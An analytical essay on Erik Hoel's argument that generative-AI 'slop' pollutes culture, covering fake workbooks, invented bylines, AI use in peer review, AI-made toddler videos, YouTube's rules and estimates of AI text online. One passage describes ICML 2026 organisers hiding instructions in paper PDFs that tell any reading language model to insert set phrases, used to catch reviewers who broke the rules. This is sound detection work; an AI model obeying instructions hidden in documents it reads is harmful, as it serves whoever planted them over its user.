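# Erik Hoel's "Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI" and the argument that AI content pollutes culture

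## Hoel's essay and op-ed, and their examples from the web and science

Erik Hoel is an American neuroscientist and writer who publishes The Intrinsic Perspective, a newsletter on Substack. In early 2024 he published an essay there, *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI*, about the text, images and video that people had begun to mass-produce with generative AI, software that learns from existing human work and creates new material on request. On 29 March 2024 The New York Times ran his op-ed on the same argument, "A.I.-Generated Garbage Is Polluting Our Culture", which The Salt Lake Tribune reprinted. In both pieces, Hoel argues that this content damages culture as waste damages a river, and that stopping it will require a law.

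Hoel grew up in his mother's independent bookshop, he said in *How AI is polluting our culture*, a WBUR radio interview from May 2024. In 2023 he published *The World Behind the World*, a nonfiction book on consciousness. He had turned down The New York Times several times before, because he thought writers should build their own audiences. In *How The New York Times beat me*, he says an editor persuaded him by arguing that the paper could influence public policy in a way a newsletter could not. In the same post he welcomes some uses of AI, including tutoring and translation, so his complaint is narrower than his essay's title suggests.

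### From semantic apocalypse to AI pollution

"AI pollution" is Hoel's term for AI-generated content, mostly low in quality and made for profit, that degrades the places where people read, watch and search. Such content is now commonly called "slop", meaning low-quality content that someone produces in quantity with AI. Hoel wrote of "dream-slop" in the essay, and others were using the word too. *Link Roundup* (2024), a blog post of 10 March, pointed readers to a video called "AI Slop World". Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025. The terms overlap, but pollution has to affect other people, so a silly AI-generated picture that its maker shows to nobody is slop but not pollution.

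Hoel's older phrase, "semantic apocalypse", comes from *The semantic apocalypse* (2019), an essay he wrote when OpenAI's GPT-2 was the best-known language model. It refers to a loss of meaning in art and language that follows from unlimited machine imitation. Hoel was responding to a line in a book of poems that GPT-2 had completed from famous openings: "Thou hast not a thousand days to tell me thou art beautiful." He found the line affecting, and was shaken that a program with no experience of days or beauty had written it. He asked readers to imagine a website that produces a new and perfect Shakespeare sonnet at every click.

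The semantic apocalypse is a worry about imitations that are too good. In the 2024 essay, Hoel announces that it has arrived, yet nearly everything he then describes is junk, and he says outright that AI is displacing people by being cheaper, not better. He tried to join the two ideas a year later, after OpenAI released an image model in March 2025 and users redrew their family photographs in the style of the Japanese animation house Studio Ghibli. In *Studio Ghibli style and the draining of meaning*, he compared the effect to semantic satiation, in which a word repeated many times stops meaning anything. On this account, the copies only need to be numerous and close enough to the original. The connection is plausible, but the two claims need different evidence. Counting junk pages would not show whether anyone finds the original films less moving, and Hoel's evidence for that is some social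 media posts and his own sadness by the third picture.

The two texts of 2024 share a metaphor but differ in focus and in what they propose. The essay is angry and centres on toddlers, whom Hoel describes as a captive audience for incoherent AI-made YouTube videos, and on OpenAI, which he faults for foreseeing malicious users but overlooking ordinary ones. He says the solution is not technical, since nobody can reliably detect AI output, and calls for a "Clean Internet Act" without saying what it would contain. In the op-ed, Hoel puts science first, criticises AI companies in general instead of OpenAI, and discusses the toddlers later, mentioning that Wired had since looked into some of the channels. He now wants the act to make watermarking compulsory, meaning that AI output would carry a hidden pattern that a detector can find later. He also says that detection works when people try, and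 offers peer review as proof.

He later reconciled the two positions on the radio, saying that nobody can reliably detect AI output unless the companies build something into it. That is coherent, but it fits poorly with the peer-review example, because nobody had built anything into those reviews.

### Workbooks, invented authors, replies and search results

Most of Hoel's examples from the wider web are things he saw on his own screen. He opens the essay with "workbooks" he found on Amazon beside his book *The World Behind the World*, which they claimed to accompany. One was priced at $9.99. He documents that the listings existed and reports that their contents were wrong. He infers that the named authors were not real people, that somebody had fed his manuscript to an AI, that the whole operation cost a few cents, and that a single sale made it profitable. These inferences are reasonable,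 but he names no seller and has no sales figures. He also gives no evidence for his claim that pretty much every published author suffers the same, or soon will. The op-ed repeats the example briefly, and the Times had outside fact-checkers review the piece. Hoel says they found one very minor mistake, but he does not say which claims they tested.

The Sports Illustrated case is much better documented, because reporters investigated it. Futurism, a technology news site, found that the magazine's website had published articles under the name of Drew Ortiz, a nonexistent man whose AI-generated portrait was for sale on another website. After Ortiz disappeared from the magazine's site, "Sora Tanaka" replaced him, with a portrait from the same seller. A person involved in making the content told Futurism that there were other invented authors, with made-up hobbies and pets. When Futurism asked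 for comment, the magazine deleted the material.

Hoel leaves Sports Illustrated's response out of both texts. Aftermath's *The Internet Is Full of AI Dogshit* reports that the magazine said a third party had supplied the articles and human writers had written them under pseudonyms. Aftermath was unconvinced, noting that this did not explain the deletions and that the magazine had announced plans earlier that year to use AI for content. The invented authors and bought headshots are well established, but machine authorship of the articles is likely rather than certain, and the magazine disputes it. Hoel states it as fact in the op-ed. He also says the articles were profitable but gives no figures.

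Hoel's evidence about social media is weaker. In the essay he tells readers that if they look at the replies to any trending post on X, formerly Twitter, they will find dozens of cheerful AI-written summaries posted to attract followers. In the op-ed he claims, slightly more carefully, that any viral post "almost certainly" has some. He did not count them in either case. Others noticed the same thing. HOLO's *AI Zombie Content Floods Internet, Turning Platforms into Ghost Towns* (2024) quotes the digital media scholar Timothy Graham, who said that nobody had designed such platforms for machines that can talk convincingly. Hoel also told WBUR that he had banned people from his own comment section for posting AI text. These accounts make the phenomenon credible, but they don't show how common it is.

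Hoel also writes that Google "often" puts AI-generated images or articles among its top results, but he gives no figures. The most concrete case came from a listener to the radio programme, Eli Hornstein, a scientist who works with plants and reptiles. He had searched for vegetarian snakes and for edible relatives of the pineapple, and said that the only answers he found were fluent, AI-written falsehoods about real species, including one that the rainbow boa eats plants. Hornstein had the expertise to see that the answers were false, but his claim that AI had written them was a judgement.

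Such judgements can go wrong, as Hoel partly admitted in the same broadcast. He described a packet of Curious George stickers for his son's birthday party, some of which showed the cartoon monkey with an automatic rifle or without skin, and then said he had no evidence that AI had made them. Careless people can produce very strange stickers without AI. All of Hoel's examples share this difficulty, because AI pollution looks a lot like the ordinary junk that came before it.

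### What the peer-review study measured

Hoel's op-ed includes an example from peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication. He reports that reviews at one AI conference used the word "meticulous" almost 3,400% more than the year before, "commendable" about 900% more and "intricate" over 1,000% more. He concludes that significant numbers of researchers "were caught" passing this work to AI, or had at least relied heavily on it while writing.

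The figures come from Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, and Hoel copies them correctly. At ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, the chance of a sentence containing "meticulous" rose 34.7-fold, an increase of 3,370%. The figures for "commendable" and "intricate" were 9.8-fold and 11.2-fold. But a large percentage rise in a rare word does not show what share of the text was AI-modified, which is the more important estimate.

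Liang and colleagues wanted to know what fraction of all the text in a body of reviews came substantially from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. They did not try to sort the reviews one by one, because tools that do so are unreliable. They began with reviews from ICLR 2018 to 2022, which predate ChatGPT and are therefore human, and had a language model write reviews of papers under the same instructions. For each adjective they then counted how often it turned up in the human sentences and how often in the machine ones. This gave them two profiles of word use, P for people and Q for the model. They treated the new reviews as a blend of the two,

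(1 − α)P + αQ,

and looked for the value of α, the machine share, that made the observed adjectives most probable.

A made-up example shows why this works without identifying anyone. Suppose "meticulous" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 30 of every 1,000 machine sentences, and 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new batch of reviews. The batch would have that rate if about 10% of its text were machine-written. But people would still have written roughly one in four of the sentences containing the word, and we can't tell from the calculation which ones. The real method does this with every adjective at once, taking into account those absent from a sentence as well as those present.

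To test the method, the team mixed human and machine reviews in known proportions and checked whether it could estimate the machine share. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points on ICLR reviews and 2.4 on reviews from a robotics conference. The best rival detector was off by 6.2 points on familiar material and 11.2 on unfamiliar material.

Liang and colleagues estimated the share of machine-written sentences in peer reviews at 10.6% for ICLR 2024, 9.1% for NeurIPS 2023, 6.5% for the robotics conference CoRL 2023 and 16.9% for EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference. The same calculation gave 1.6% for ICLR reviews from before ChatGPT, where the true figure must be about zero, which roughly indicates the method's error. They found no significant rise in reviews for 15 Nature portfolio journals. Hoel mentions that other major conferences showed similar patterns but omits the journals.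 The omission matters because his passage is about "science", while the evidence in early 2024 was of a change in AI research.

None of this really supports the word "caught". The researchers didn't identify any individual reviewers, and the 10.6% of sentences could have come from a few people who pasted in whole reviews or from many who had a paragraph rewritten. The team did rule out the most innocent explanation, spelling and grammar correction, because using ChatGPT for that barely changed the estimate. But when they had a model expand a reviewer's bullet points into full prose, the method flagged the result as machine text, and they think this may account for much of what they saw. They write that they do not believe many reviewers were using ChatGPT to write entire reviews, as Hoel's headline version has it. His fallback wording, about lots of AI assistance, is close to the finding.

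Hoel's argument about detection fails because of the same misreading. He writes that the researchers detected AI output with surprisingly high accuracy because "they actually tried". But what they estimated accurately was a total, which doesn't help an editor who wants to know whether a particular review was written by AI. Watermarks are meant for that second kind of detection.

The evidence supports Hoel's point about deadlines, since reviews submitted in the last three days had a somewhat higher machine share. He doesn't mention another finding that would have helped his case. Reviews that most resembled the other reviews of the same paper tended to have more machine text, so authors may have been getting several versions of one generic opinion instead of several independent ones. This is only a correlation, but it is closer to evidence of harm than any count of adjectives, and Liang and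 colleagues themselves compare it with what one would expect in an "unpolluted" body of text.

### Reviews in 2026

The use of AI in peer review has since grown a lot. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram, which makes an AI-text detector, that about 21% of the official reviews at ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated. This is a share of whole reviews, while the earlier 10.6% was a share of sentences, so the rate has not necessarily doubled. But if Pangram is even roughly right, the practice that Liang and colleagues thought uncommon in 2023 has become common.

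The best evidence comes from an experiment at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with 24,661 submissions. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers under two policies. One banned language models, while the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. In a sample of the reviews, Pangram's detector classed 52.2% as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for papers under the looser policy. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model.

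At least two things could explain the gap between what people admitted and what the software flagged. Reviewers may be reluctant to confess, and the organisers had excluded from the survey those already found to have broken the rules. Detectors also make mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classified human reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished them. The true rate under the ban is probably between the two figures.

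The organisers caught some researchers directly by hiding instructions in the PDF of each paper under the ban. The instructions told any language model that read the file to include two particular phrases in its output. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of about 170,000, which made a chance match almost impossible, and checked each hit by hand. About 1.5% of some 53,000 reviews contained both phrases. The conference rejected 497 papers submitted by 398 reviewers who had broken the rule. The method resembles one that Hoel attributes to schoolteachers, who hide odd requests in essay prompts. It caught only reviewers who uploaded the file and did not check the output carefully.

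As far as the experiment could measure, all this had little effect on the science. The organisers moved a random tenth of the papers whose authors had accepted the looser policy to the ban. Reviewers wrote noticeably more of those reviews themselves, yet the acceptance rate was 27.0% against 26.5%, and the average scores were practically identical. Reviews under the looser policy ran about 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the process rated them slightly better, partly, it seems, because of their length. The experiment did not measure whether the reviews were correct or useful to the authors, and both groups contained plenty of AI text, so it cannot show that AI reviewing in general is harmless. But anyone who claims that AI has damaged the judgement of papers has to explain why a substantial change in its use left the decisions almost unchanged.

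### Where help ends and a scam begins

Hoel thinks the problem with AI in science goes deeper than cheating, because there is no clear line between a scam and the product's intended use. He cites a medical journal paper, later retracted, that included an AI-drawn rat with enormous genitals. He worries more about another figure in the paper, a diagram of a regulatory pathway with invented labels, because a reader might have believed it. The paper had passed peer review, and Hoel suggests that an AI might have reviewed it, though he says this is speculation.

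The harder case is published papers that contained the phrase "As an A.I. language model", left over from a chatbot's reply. Hoel had collected examples about two weeks earlier in a newsletter post, *Lit mag Guernica implodes, LLMs beat neuroscientists, CS vs. Philosophy deathmatch*, where he doubted that scammy use of AI can be clearly distinguished from using it as intended, "to do the cognitive work for you". In the op-ed, he asks whether the authors' use of AI would have been fine if they had simply deleted the phrase.

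The phrase shows that a model wrote the passage and that no author read it carefully before submitting it. Deleting the phrase destroys the evidence but changes neither fact. If a researcher ran the experiment, wrote a clumsy account of it in a second language, had a model smooth the sentences and checked every one, little seems wrong apart from some embarrassment, with or without the phrase. If an author has a model summarise literature that the author has never opened, the paper is unreliable however clean the text, and deleting the phrase makes matters worse because readers lose the one warning they had. The answer to Hoel's question therefore depends on who did the thinking and who checked the result, and the phrase doesn't establish either.

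This suggests that the line is easier to state than he allows. The looser ICML policy allows reviewers to use AI for help with comprehension and prose but not to delegate judgement, and it holds them responsible for everything in the review, whatever tool produced it. Most respondents to the survey by Kim and colleagues leaned the same way, supporting AI for polishing but wary of using it to assess a paper's strengths and weaknesses. What a reviewer has agreed to also matters, because breaking a promise is wrong even when the act would otherwise be harmless. The ICML rules let some reviewers polish a review with ChatGPT and forbade others to do so.

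Hoel expected that most people would fail to keep to the line until clearer norms existed, and the survey supports him. ICML put its norms in writing, with reminders on every paper, yet 36.5% of the reviewers under the looser policy reported at least one use that it forbade. The reasons were often pressure of work and uncertainty about where permitted help stopped. A reviewer who asks a model to explain a proof, and learns from the explanation that the proof has a gap, has arguably delegated some judgement without meaning to.

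### How far the pieces travelled

Beyond the Times and the papers that syndicated it, the op-ed reached readers through a summary in the magazine The Week and through blogs, where the claim about peer review became stronger. *About AI* (2024), a post on the blog Cultural Snow, says that researchers use AI to conduct the reviews and so remove human criticism altogether, which goes beyond what Liang and colleagues had found. On the day the op-ed was published, the blog New Savanna responded with *What are the chances that the current boom in AI will "stupidify" us…?* (2024), which took the op-ed's passage on peer review as proof that AI researchers were "cheating on themselves" out of careerism. Its author did not know whether a Clean Internet Act would come about or would work if it did.

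After the Times, Hoel probably reached his widest audience on 21 May 2024, when On Point, a talk programme from the Boston public radio station WBUR, gave him an hour. Other public stations, including LAist in Los Angeles, also posted the episode. Listeners sent in examples they had seen, such as a Facebook post seeking greetings, with a picture of a toddler in an oxygen mask beside a birthday cake. Lukas Ringland, calling from New South Wales, saw no fundamental shift. He said people already lived among "the slop", by which he meant messages from marketing departments with no connection to the work they described.

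## AI-made videos for toddlers and the idea of "cognitive micronutrients"

WBUR opened its programme with children's videos of the kind that Hoel attacks in *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI*. He describes YouTube clips in which stiff digital characters come and go without explanation, under titles that don't match the content. One video covers some of the shapes in its title, then drifts into random tasks, bad grammar and filler songs. Another example in the essay is singing parrots with double beaks and four eyes. On the radio, Hoel added that such videos are full of mistakes, such as a narrator calling a hexagon a pentagon.

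Hoel asks whether human-made culture normally contains "cognitive micro-nutrients" that a mind needs, such as cohesive plots and sentences, detail, reasons for the transitions, and an overall shape. Toddlers watch AI-made videos in large quantities, and he suspects that the videos may harm them because they lack the coherent plots and sentences that developing brains may need. He doesn't claim to have shown this harm, and says that nobody knows the effects.

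### Were the videos AI-made?

Hoel's examples support the claim about quantity less than he suggests. He writes that a single channel made $1.2 million from AI-generated "educational content", and links to a video about it whose makers, he says, are bragging. WBUR played parts of a tutorial that gives the same figure. Its host, Dave Espino, runs a channel called Making Money With AI, but his example was Lucas and Friends, a learning channel with 917,000 subscribers that belongs to the app company RV AppStudios. In the extract WBUR broadcast, Espino tells viewers that they "could create that type of animation using AI". He is advising them on how to imitate the channel, which doesn't show that the channel itself used AI. RV AppStudios may well have used it, but a tutorial by an outsider promoting a way to make money is poor evidence that it did.

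The parrots come from a how-to video for people who want to make AI music videos. They show what software could produce in early 2024, but Hoel gives no evidence that any toddler watched them. He also found a channel with 11.7 million subscribers, but he judged by eye that AI had made its videos.

Kate Knibbs, a reporter at Wired, went further. In an interview for KARE 11's *AI animation is being used to target kids on YouTube*, she said it had taken her weeks to identify a handful of AI-generated channels because almost nobody discloses the use of AI. She sent her examples to Reality Defender, a company that makes detection software, which found at least one AI-generated element in every video. This is good evidence that children's channels, some with millions of followers, were using AI. But a human-made cartoon with a synthetic voice would also meet that test, and its story could be perfectly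 coherent.

### What toddlers watch

The research group of Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, studied what toddlers watch on YouTube. *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* (Woods, McClure and colleagues, 2026) covers 361 two-year-olds, 258 of whom watched YouTube at least occasionally. Parents of regular viewers supplied links to the last ten videos their child had watched, and trained coders rated the 1,032 videos they could still find.

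The viewing histories date from 2022 to 2024, and the team did not record whether AI had made a video, but the upload dates give a rough indication. Half of the videos had been on YouTube for more than 3.6 years by June 2025, so they were uploaded before late 2021, and three quarters were uploaded before the spring of 2023. So most of what these children watched was older than the tools Hoel blames. He may have been right about new uploads when he wrote that YouTube for kids was quickly becoming a stream of synthetic content, but he was not describing what a typical toddler watched.

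By 2026 there were many more AI-made videos for toddlers. Arijeta Lajka's *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed* describes a New York Times review of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. Over several weeks, the reporters watched popular channels such as CoComelon and Ms. Rachel in a private browser, then scrolled for 15 minutes at a time through the Shorts (brief vertical videos) that YouTube recommended next. They identified AI-made videos by YouTube's labels and visible errors, and checked their judgements with detection software. They found animals with extra limbs, garbled text and alphabet videos that taught nothing discernible, mostly in clips of under 30 seconds.

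The most widely repeated figure from this review is that more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. It comes from a single 15-minute session that followed CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", and Lajka gives no rate for the other sessions. The session used a private browser with no viewing history, so it shows what YouTube offers a new, anonymous viewer scrolling through Shorts. By contrast, the Michigan toddlers' videos had a median length of about 12 minutes.

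Upload counts are an even less reliable guide to viewing. In *5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For*, Carla Engelbrecht, who has made children's media for Sesame Street, PBS Kids and Netflix, examined a channel called JoJoFunland. Between 5 August 2025 and 20 January 2026, the channel posted 7,770 videos, about one every half hour, and got 3.1 million views, or about 400 per video. Three similar channels on her list averaged roughly 200 to 370 views per video. One CoComelon video has almost 8.5 billion views, well over two thousand times JoJoFunland's total.

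Hardly anyone sees most of this output, but some of the videos have very large audiences. Engelbrecht also found an AI-made video of dinosaurs menacing a baby that reached nearly 21 million views in two weeks. Toddlers certainly encounter such videos now, but how much of an ordinary child's viewing they make up is still unknown.

### Do developing brains need coherent stories?

Hoel's overfitted brain hypothesis, which he proposed in 2021 and explained on WBUR, is a theory of why people might need stories and not only enjoy them. The term comes from machine learning, where a model overfits if it learns its training examples so closely that it handles new ones badly. A program that has seen sheep only on grass, for instance, may learn to look for grass and miss a sheep on a beach. Hoel thinks brains run the same risk because people become fitted to their daily routines. He thinks dreams probably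 evolved in part to take the brain outside that experience, and that fiction does something similar for people who are awake.

It isn't clear that this predicts any harm from the videos. One clip in the Times review shows a horse with two arms and four legs hatching from an egg, which is well outside a two-year-old's daily experience. In dreams, too, characters vanish and scenes change for no reason, and Hoel himself called the videos "dream-slop". If incoherent dreams help a brain to generalise, he needs to explain why incoherent cartoons wouldn't. On air, he worried about a culture filled with text that is "the most obvious continuation" of what came before. That worry about predictability applies much better to the endless alphabet songs than to the parrots.

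Hoel could argue from his hypothesis that the videos cause harm if he also assumed that toddlers watch a lot of them. A toddler who watches near-identical clips for hours every day might overfit to them, because the clips are the child's routine. But the same would be true of a human-made cartoon on a loop, so the danger would be repetition rather than incoherence. The hypothesis isn't needed to explain why a mislabelled hexagon is harmful, since any learner given inconsistent labels will learn more slowly. Hoel told WBUR's listeners that neuroscience is "a bunch of competing narratives and hypotheses", and that his idea is one of them.

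Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told Lajka that short videos usually move too fast for children under five and end before any story or meaningful context can develop. The experts in the article said that these children learn best from a clear narrative with characters they can become attached to. In *Behind the Screen*, a Brookings Institution webinar held in July 2026, Radesky said that high-quality educational media is associated with better language skills, and low-quality media with a higher risk of behavioural and sleep problems.

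These are correlations, and the families differ in other ways. Woods and colleagues found that children from higher-income homes watched better videos. The researchers also gave the two-year-olds three tests of self-control and mental flexibility, such as waiting for a bell before taking a snack. Scores were not significantly associated with how much flashy, branded or wish-fulfilling content the children watched. This is weak evidence against a large effect, because the team tested the children only once and many could not finish the tasks. It also isn't evidence about AI videos in particular.

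Another difficulty with the nutrition comparison is that people develop a deficiency when their whole diet lacks something, not just one food. Toddlers also get sentences and stories from parents, siblings and picture books. In the Michigan sample, the median child watched about an hour of television and video a day, so for most of these children bad videos could cause a deficiency only by displacing something better. Such displacement is more plausible for the heaviest viewers, who watched more than five hours a day.

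No published experiment seems to have tested what children learn from AI-made videos. Among the nearest studies, *A novel approach to exploring infant gaze patterns with AI-manipulated videos* examines attention, by comparing how children aged 12 to 14 months look at AI-manipulated videos and the originals. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) sorts videos into 26 types of risk to help software flag them, and does not test children. Researchers could run a simple experiment by showing some three-year-olds an alphabet video with the usual errors and others a corrected version of the same length, then seeing which letters each group could name. The effects of months of viewing, which are what Hoel is worried about, would be much harder to study.

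### Bad children's videos before AI

One objection is that YouTube's videos for children were already poor before generative AI. In the 2017 scandal known as Elsagate, thousands of videos used characters such as Elsa from *Frozen* and Peppa Pig to show children violence and sexual themes. In the Michigan sample, most of which is older than generative video, only 16.7% of the videos that coders could rate had strong educational content, while 39.1% had distracting effects such as flashing animations and pointless giggling. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI videos for children full time, told Lajka that children's television has relied on visual effects for years and that she follows its model.

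People who think AI has changed something important reply that it has removed the limit on how many videos can be made and the adult who used to watch them. Engelbrecht points out that even a lazy cartoon once needed an animator. Knibbs told KARE 11 that children might now be watching videos that no other human has watched.

The errors support this reply. *AI 'Slop' Is Flooding Children's Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (Emily Tate Sullivan, 2026) describes a song about the American states with subtitles such as "Ribio Island" and "Conmecticut". In a JoJoFunland song about car travel, children ride without seatbelts and sing that "green means right". Even a human animator with terrible taste would probably notice a misspelling of Rhode Island. Unlike the makers of Elsagate videos, who disguised what they were doing, these creators seem not to have checked their work. They are the ordinary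 users Hoel had in mind when he criticised OpenAI.

Some of the errors are also physically dangerous. Sullivan lists videos in which a baby eats whole grapes, a choking hazard, and honey, which can cause infant botulism. In another, a teacher eats raw elderberries, which are toxic. Toddlers imitate what they see, so the concern is reasonable, although Sullivan does not report any child being harmed by copying one of these videos.

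This evidence doesn't show that AI itself is the problem. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, said at the Brookings Institution event that what matters is whether people design a programme around child development, and Engelbrecht makes educational videos with AI herself. Hoel tested the technology in 2024 by asking Claude for easy reading sentences for his son, and it kept including words like "was", in which the "s" sounds like a "z". That was a failure of the models of the time. The misspelt state names of 2026 are better evidence of carelessness, since anyone who watched the video could have caught them. A correct, well-plotted AI cartoon would contain most of the micronutrients on Hoel's list. If he still objected to it, it would have to be for the reason behind the semantic apocalypse, or because, as he also complains in the essay, these children lack human contact even in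 what they watch.

### YouTube's rules and the Fairplay letter

YouTube's rules on AI disclosure largely miss the videos that toddlers watch. In March 2024 it began requiring creators to disclose realistic AI content, but it exempted animation. In May 2026 it began to detect and label AI videos automatically. According to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*, labels for photorealistic videos now appear directly below the player, or on the picture itself for Shorts. For animated videos, any disclosure stays in the expanded description, which a parent has to open. Mashable's *AI content to be automatically labeled on YouTube* (2026) adds that the new labels do not apply to YouTube Kids, the company's separate app for children up to 12.

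Other rules concern quality. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) notes that in July 2025 YouTube updated its guidelines on mass-produced and repetitive videos, which YouTube calls "inauthentic" content. YouTube can also withhold advertising income from highly repetitive children's videos. A spokesman told Catherina Gioino, for *AI 'slop' is flooding YouTube Kids* (2026), that the company limits AI content on YouTube Kids to a small set of high-quality channels and is developing labels. The Times reporters still found AI videos there easily, though Sullivan found none of her examples on the app. Stricter rules for YouTube Kids would reach few of the youngest viewers. Of the Michigan two-year-olds, 175 regularly watched only the main site and 20 watched only YouTube Kids.

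YouTube has mostly enforced these rules after journalists supplied examples. It stopped five channels from earning ad revenue when the Times asked about them, and terminated seven in response to Sullivan's article. Rachel Franz of Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, told Gioino this was a "Band-Aid approach". She pointed out that YouTube had removed 150,000 videos during Elsagate, so it can act on a large scale.

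On 1 April 2026 Fairplay sent the heads of Google and YouTube an open letter signed by more than 200 organisations and experts, including Radesky and the American Federation of Teachers. In Fairplay's *AI-Generated Content for Kids* (2026), the signatories ask YouTube to label all AI-generated content, ban it from YouTube Kids and from "made for kids" videos on the main site, and stop recommending it to anyone under 18. They also want a parental control that keeps AI content off by default, and they want Google to stop investing in AI videos for children.

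The letter is less consistent about the evidence. The signatories concede that much is unknown about how AI content affects children, yet state that the videos are "already having profound impacts on children right now". They also quote the Times's 40% figure without mentioning that it came from one session. They argue more convincingly for precaution on the grounds that YouTube is recommending these videos to very young children, who can't judge them for themselves, without research showing any benefit.

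Precaution is a better argument for checks than for a complete ban, which would also remove carefully made programmes like Engelbrecht's. Engelbrecht proposes that a channel posting faster than any human team could work should earn no advertising money until a person has reviewed it and confirmed that it has educational value. That rule would have stopped JoJoFunland's income within days, and YouTube could apply it without first deciding which videos AI had made.

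## The comparison with environmental pollution

Hoel draws on ecology to explain why people publish such videos and why he thinks only a law will stop them. *Here lies the internet, murdered by generative AI* quotes at length from "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 article in *Science* by the American ecologist Garrett Hardin.

Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to everyone. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but everyone who uses the pasture shares the loss of grass. Suppose the animal is worth b to its owner and the lost grass is worth c to all N herdsmen together. The owner's share of the loss is only c/N, so he gains by adding the animal whenever b is greater than c/N, even if c is much greater than b and the group loses overall. Every herdsman has the same incentive, and together they ruin the pasture.

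Hardin argued that pollution works the same way, except that people put something into the commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner who dumps waste in a river bears only a small share of the damage, and that share is less than the cost of cleaning the waste first. His examples include sewage, fumes and "distracting and unpleasant advertising signs", so his idea of pollution already included distractions. Most of the article is about population growth, which Hardin wanted to limit by coercion. Hoel doesn't mention this, and his argument doesn't depend on it.

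Across the essay and the op-ed, Hoel's version runs as follows:

1. Human culture is a shared resource.
2. Generative AI makes low-quality content almost free to produce.
3. Each producer keeps the gain from such content, while the harm spreads over everyone.
4. AI companies will not restrain themselves, because restraint would cost them money.
5. The restraint therefore has to come from outside, through regulation.

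The harm can exceed the gain, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a video costs $1 to make with AI, earns $3 from advertising, and wastes time worth a tenth of a cent to each of 10,000 viewers. The maker gains $2 and the viewers together lose $10, though none of them loses enough to complain about. If the video had cost $50 to make, nobody would have made it. Economists call the viewers' loss an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one who causes it.

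A tenth of a cent is a modest assumption, since someone whose time is worth $20 an hour loses that much in less than a fifth of a second. But the argument depends on the content being bad, because the harm would vanish if the video also gave each viewer a tenth of a cent's worth of amusement. And unlike the herdsmen in Hardin's pasture, who suffer from their own overgrazing, someone who makes videos for other people's children may lose nothing.

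### Actors and users

The maker of the video in this example needn't wish anyone harm, just as a factory owner can poison a river while wanting only to save money. Hoel uses this point against OpenAI, which he says kept talking about "actors" when it should have been talking about "users" in its announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

Hoel is mostly right that OpenAI did not consider that ordinary people using AI writing assistants might fill the web with dull text. OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model at first because it feared four malicious uses: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam or phishing. It listed "AI writing assistants" separately, as a benefit.

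OpenAI did see part of the problem, though. It wrote that the technology was reducing the cost of fake content and acknowledged that there could be malicious uses it could not yet anticipate. It also used the phrase "shared online commons", although the threat it had in mind there was organised trolling. In a later post about GPT-2, it mentioned "high-volume/low-yield operations like spam and phishing", which comes close to the economics Hoel describes. It did not foresee that people with no wish to deceive anyone would find the same economics attractive.

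Not all of Hoel's examples fit his distinction. Someone who sells a nonsensical workbook under an invented author's name is deceiving the buyer, and "malicious actor" seems a fair description of them.

### How much AI content there is

Hoel told WBUR in May 2024 that it would not surprise him if AI was producing 5% of online content. This was a good guess. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. Working back from the paper's growth rates gives roughly 8% for May 2024.

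Other estimates differ, partly because researchers count different things. In Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Samuel Bestvater ran English-language pages from the same archive through one of the same detectors and found signs of AI authorship in 10% of those from July 2026. Visokay and colleagues also corrected for AI text that detectors miss and human text they wrongly flag, and left out very short pages, which may explain some of the gap. Pew's figure was 35% among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but Pew cautions that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date and that these are not a random subset.

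Jonas Dolezal and colleagues also found 35%, for websites newly published by mid-2025. According to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), the marketing agency Graphite found that AI had written most of the text in about half of new English-language articles, a share that had barely changed since early 2025. But Visokay and colleagues found that growth had sped up from 4.6 to 8.1 percentage points a year. Both can be true, because the AI share of the whole web keeps rising as new pages join or replace old ones, even if the share among new articles stays level.

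These figures support Hoel's claim about quantity, but they don't measure pollution. They include pages that a person wrote carefully and then edited with AI, and even a page written by AI can be useful. Dolezal and colleagues come closer to measuring an effect. According to FlowingData's *Estimating how much text on the internet is generated* (2026), they found evidence that AI text makes the web less varied in meaning and more positive in tone, but they didn't find every effect they tested for.

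Where the text appears also matters. Visokay and colleagues sorted websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5% in the least central, made up of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. Links don't measure how many people visit a site, however, and nobody seems to have estimated how much of what people read on the web is AI-written.

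Music streaming services can compare how much AI music is uploaded with how much is played. In *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, Wendel (2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. Yet these tracks account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams in 2025 were fraudulent. In a typical fraud, someone uploads tracks and has software play them to collect royalties. This mainly harms other musicians, who are paid from the same pool of money, and it can happen even if hardly anyone hears the tracks.

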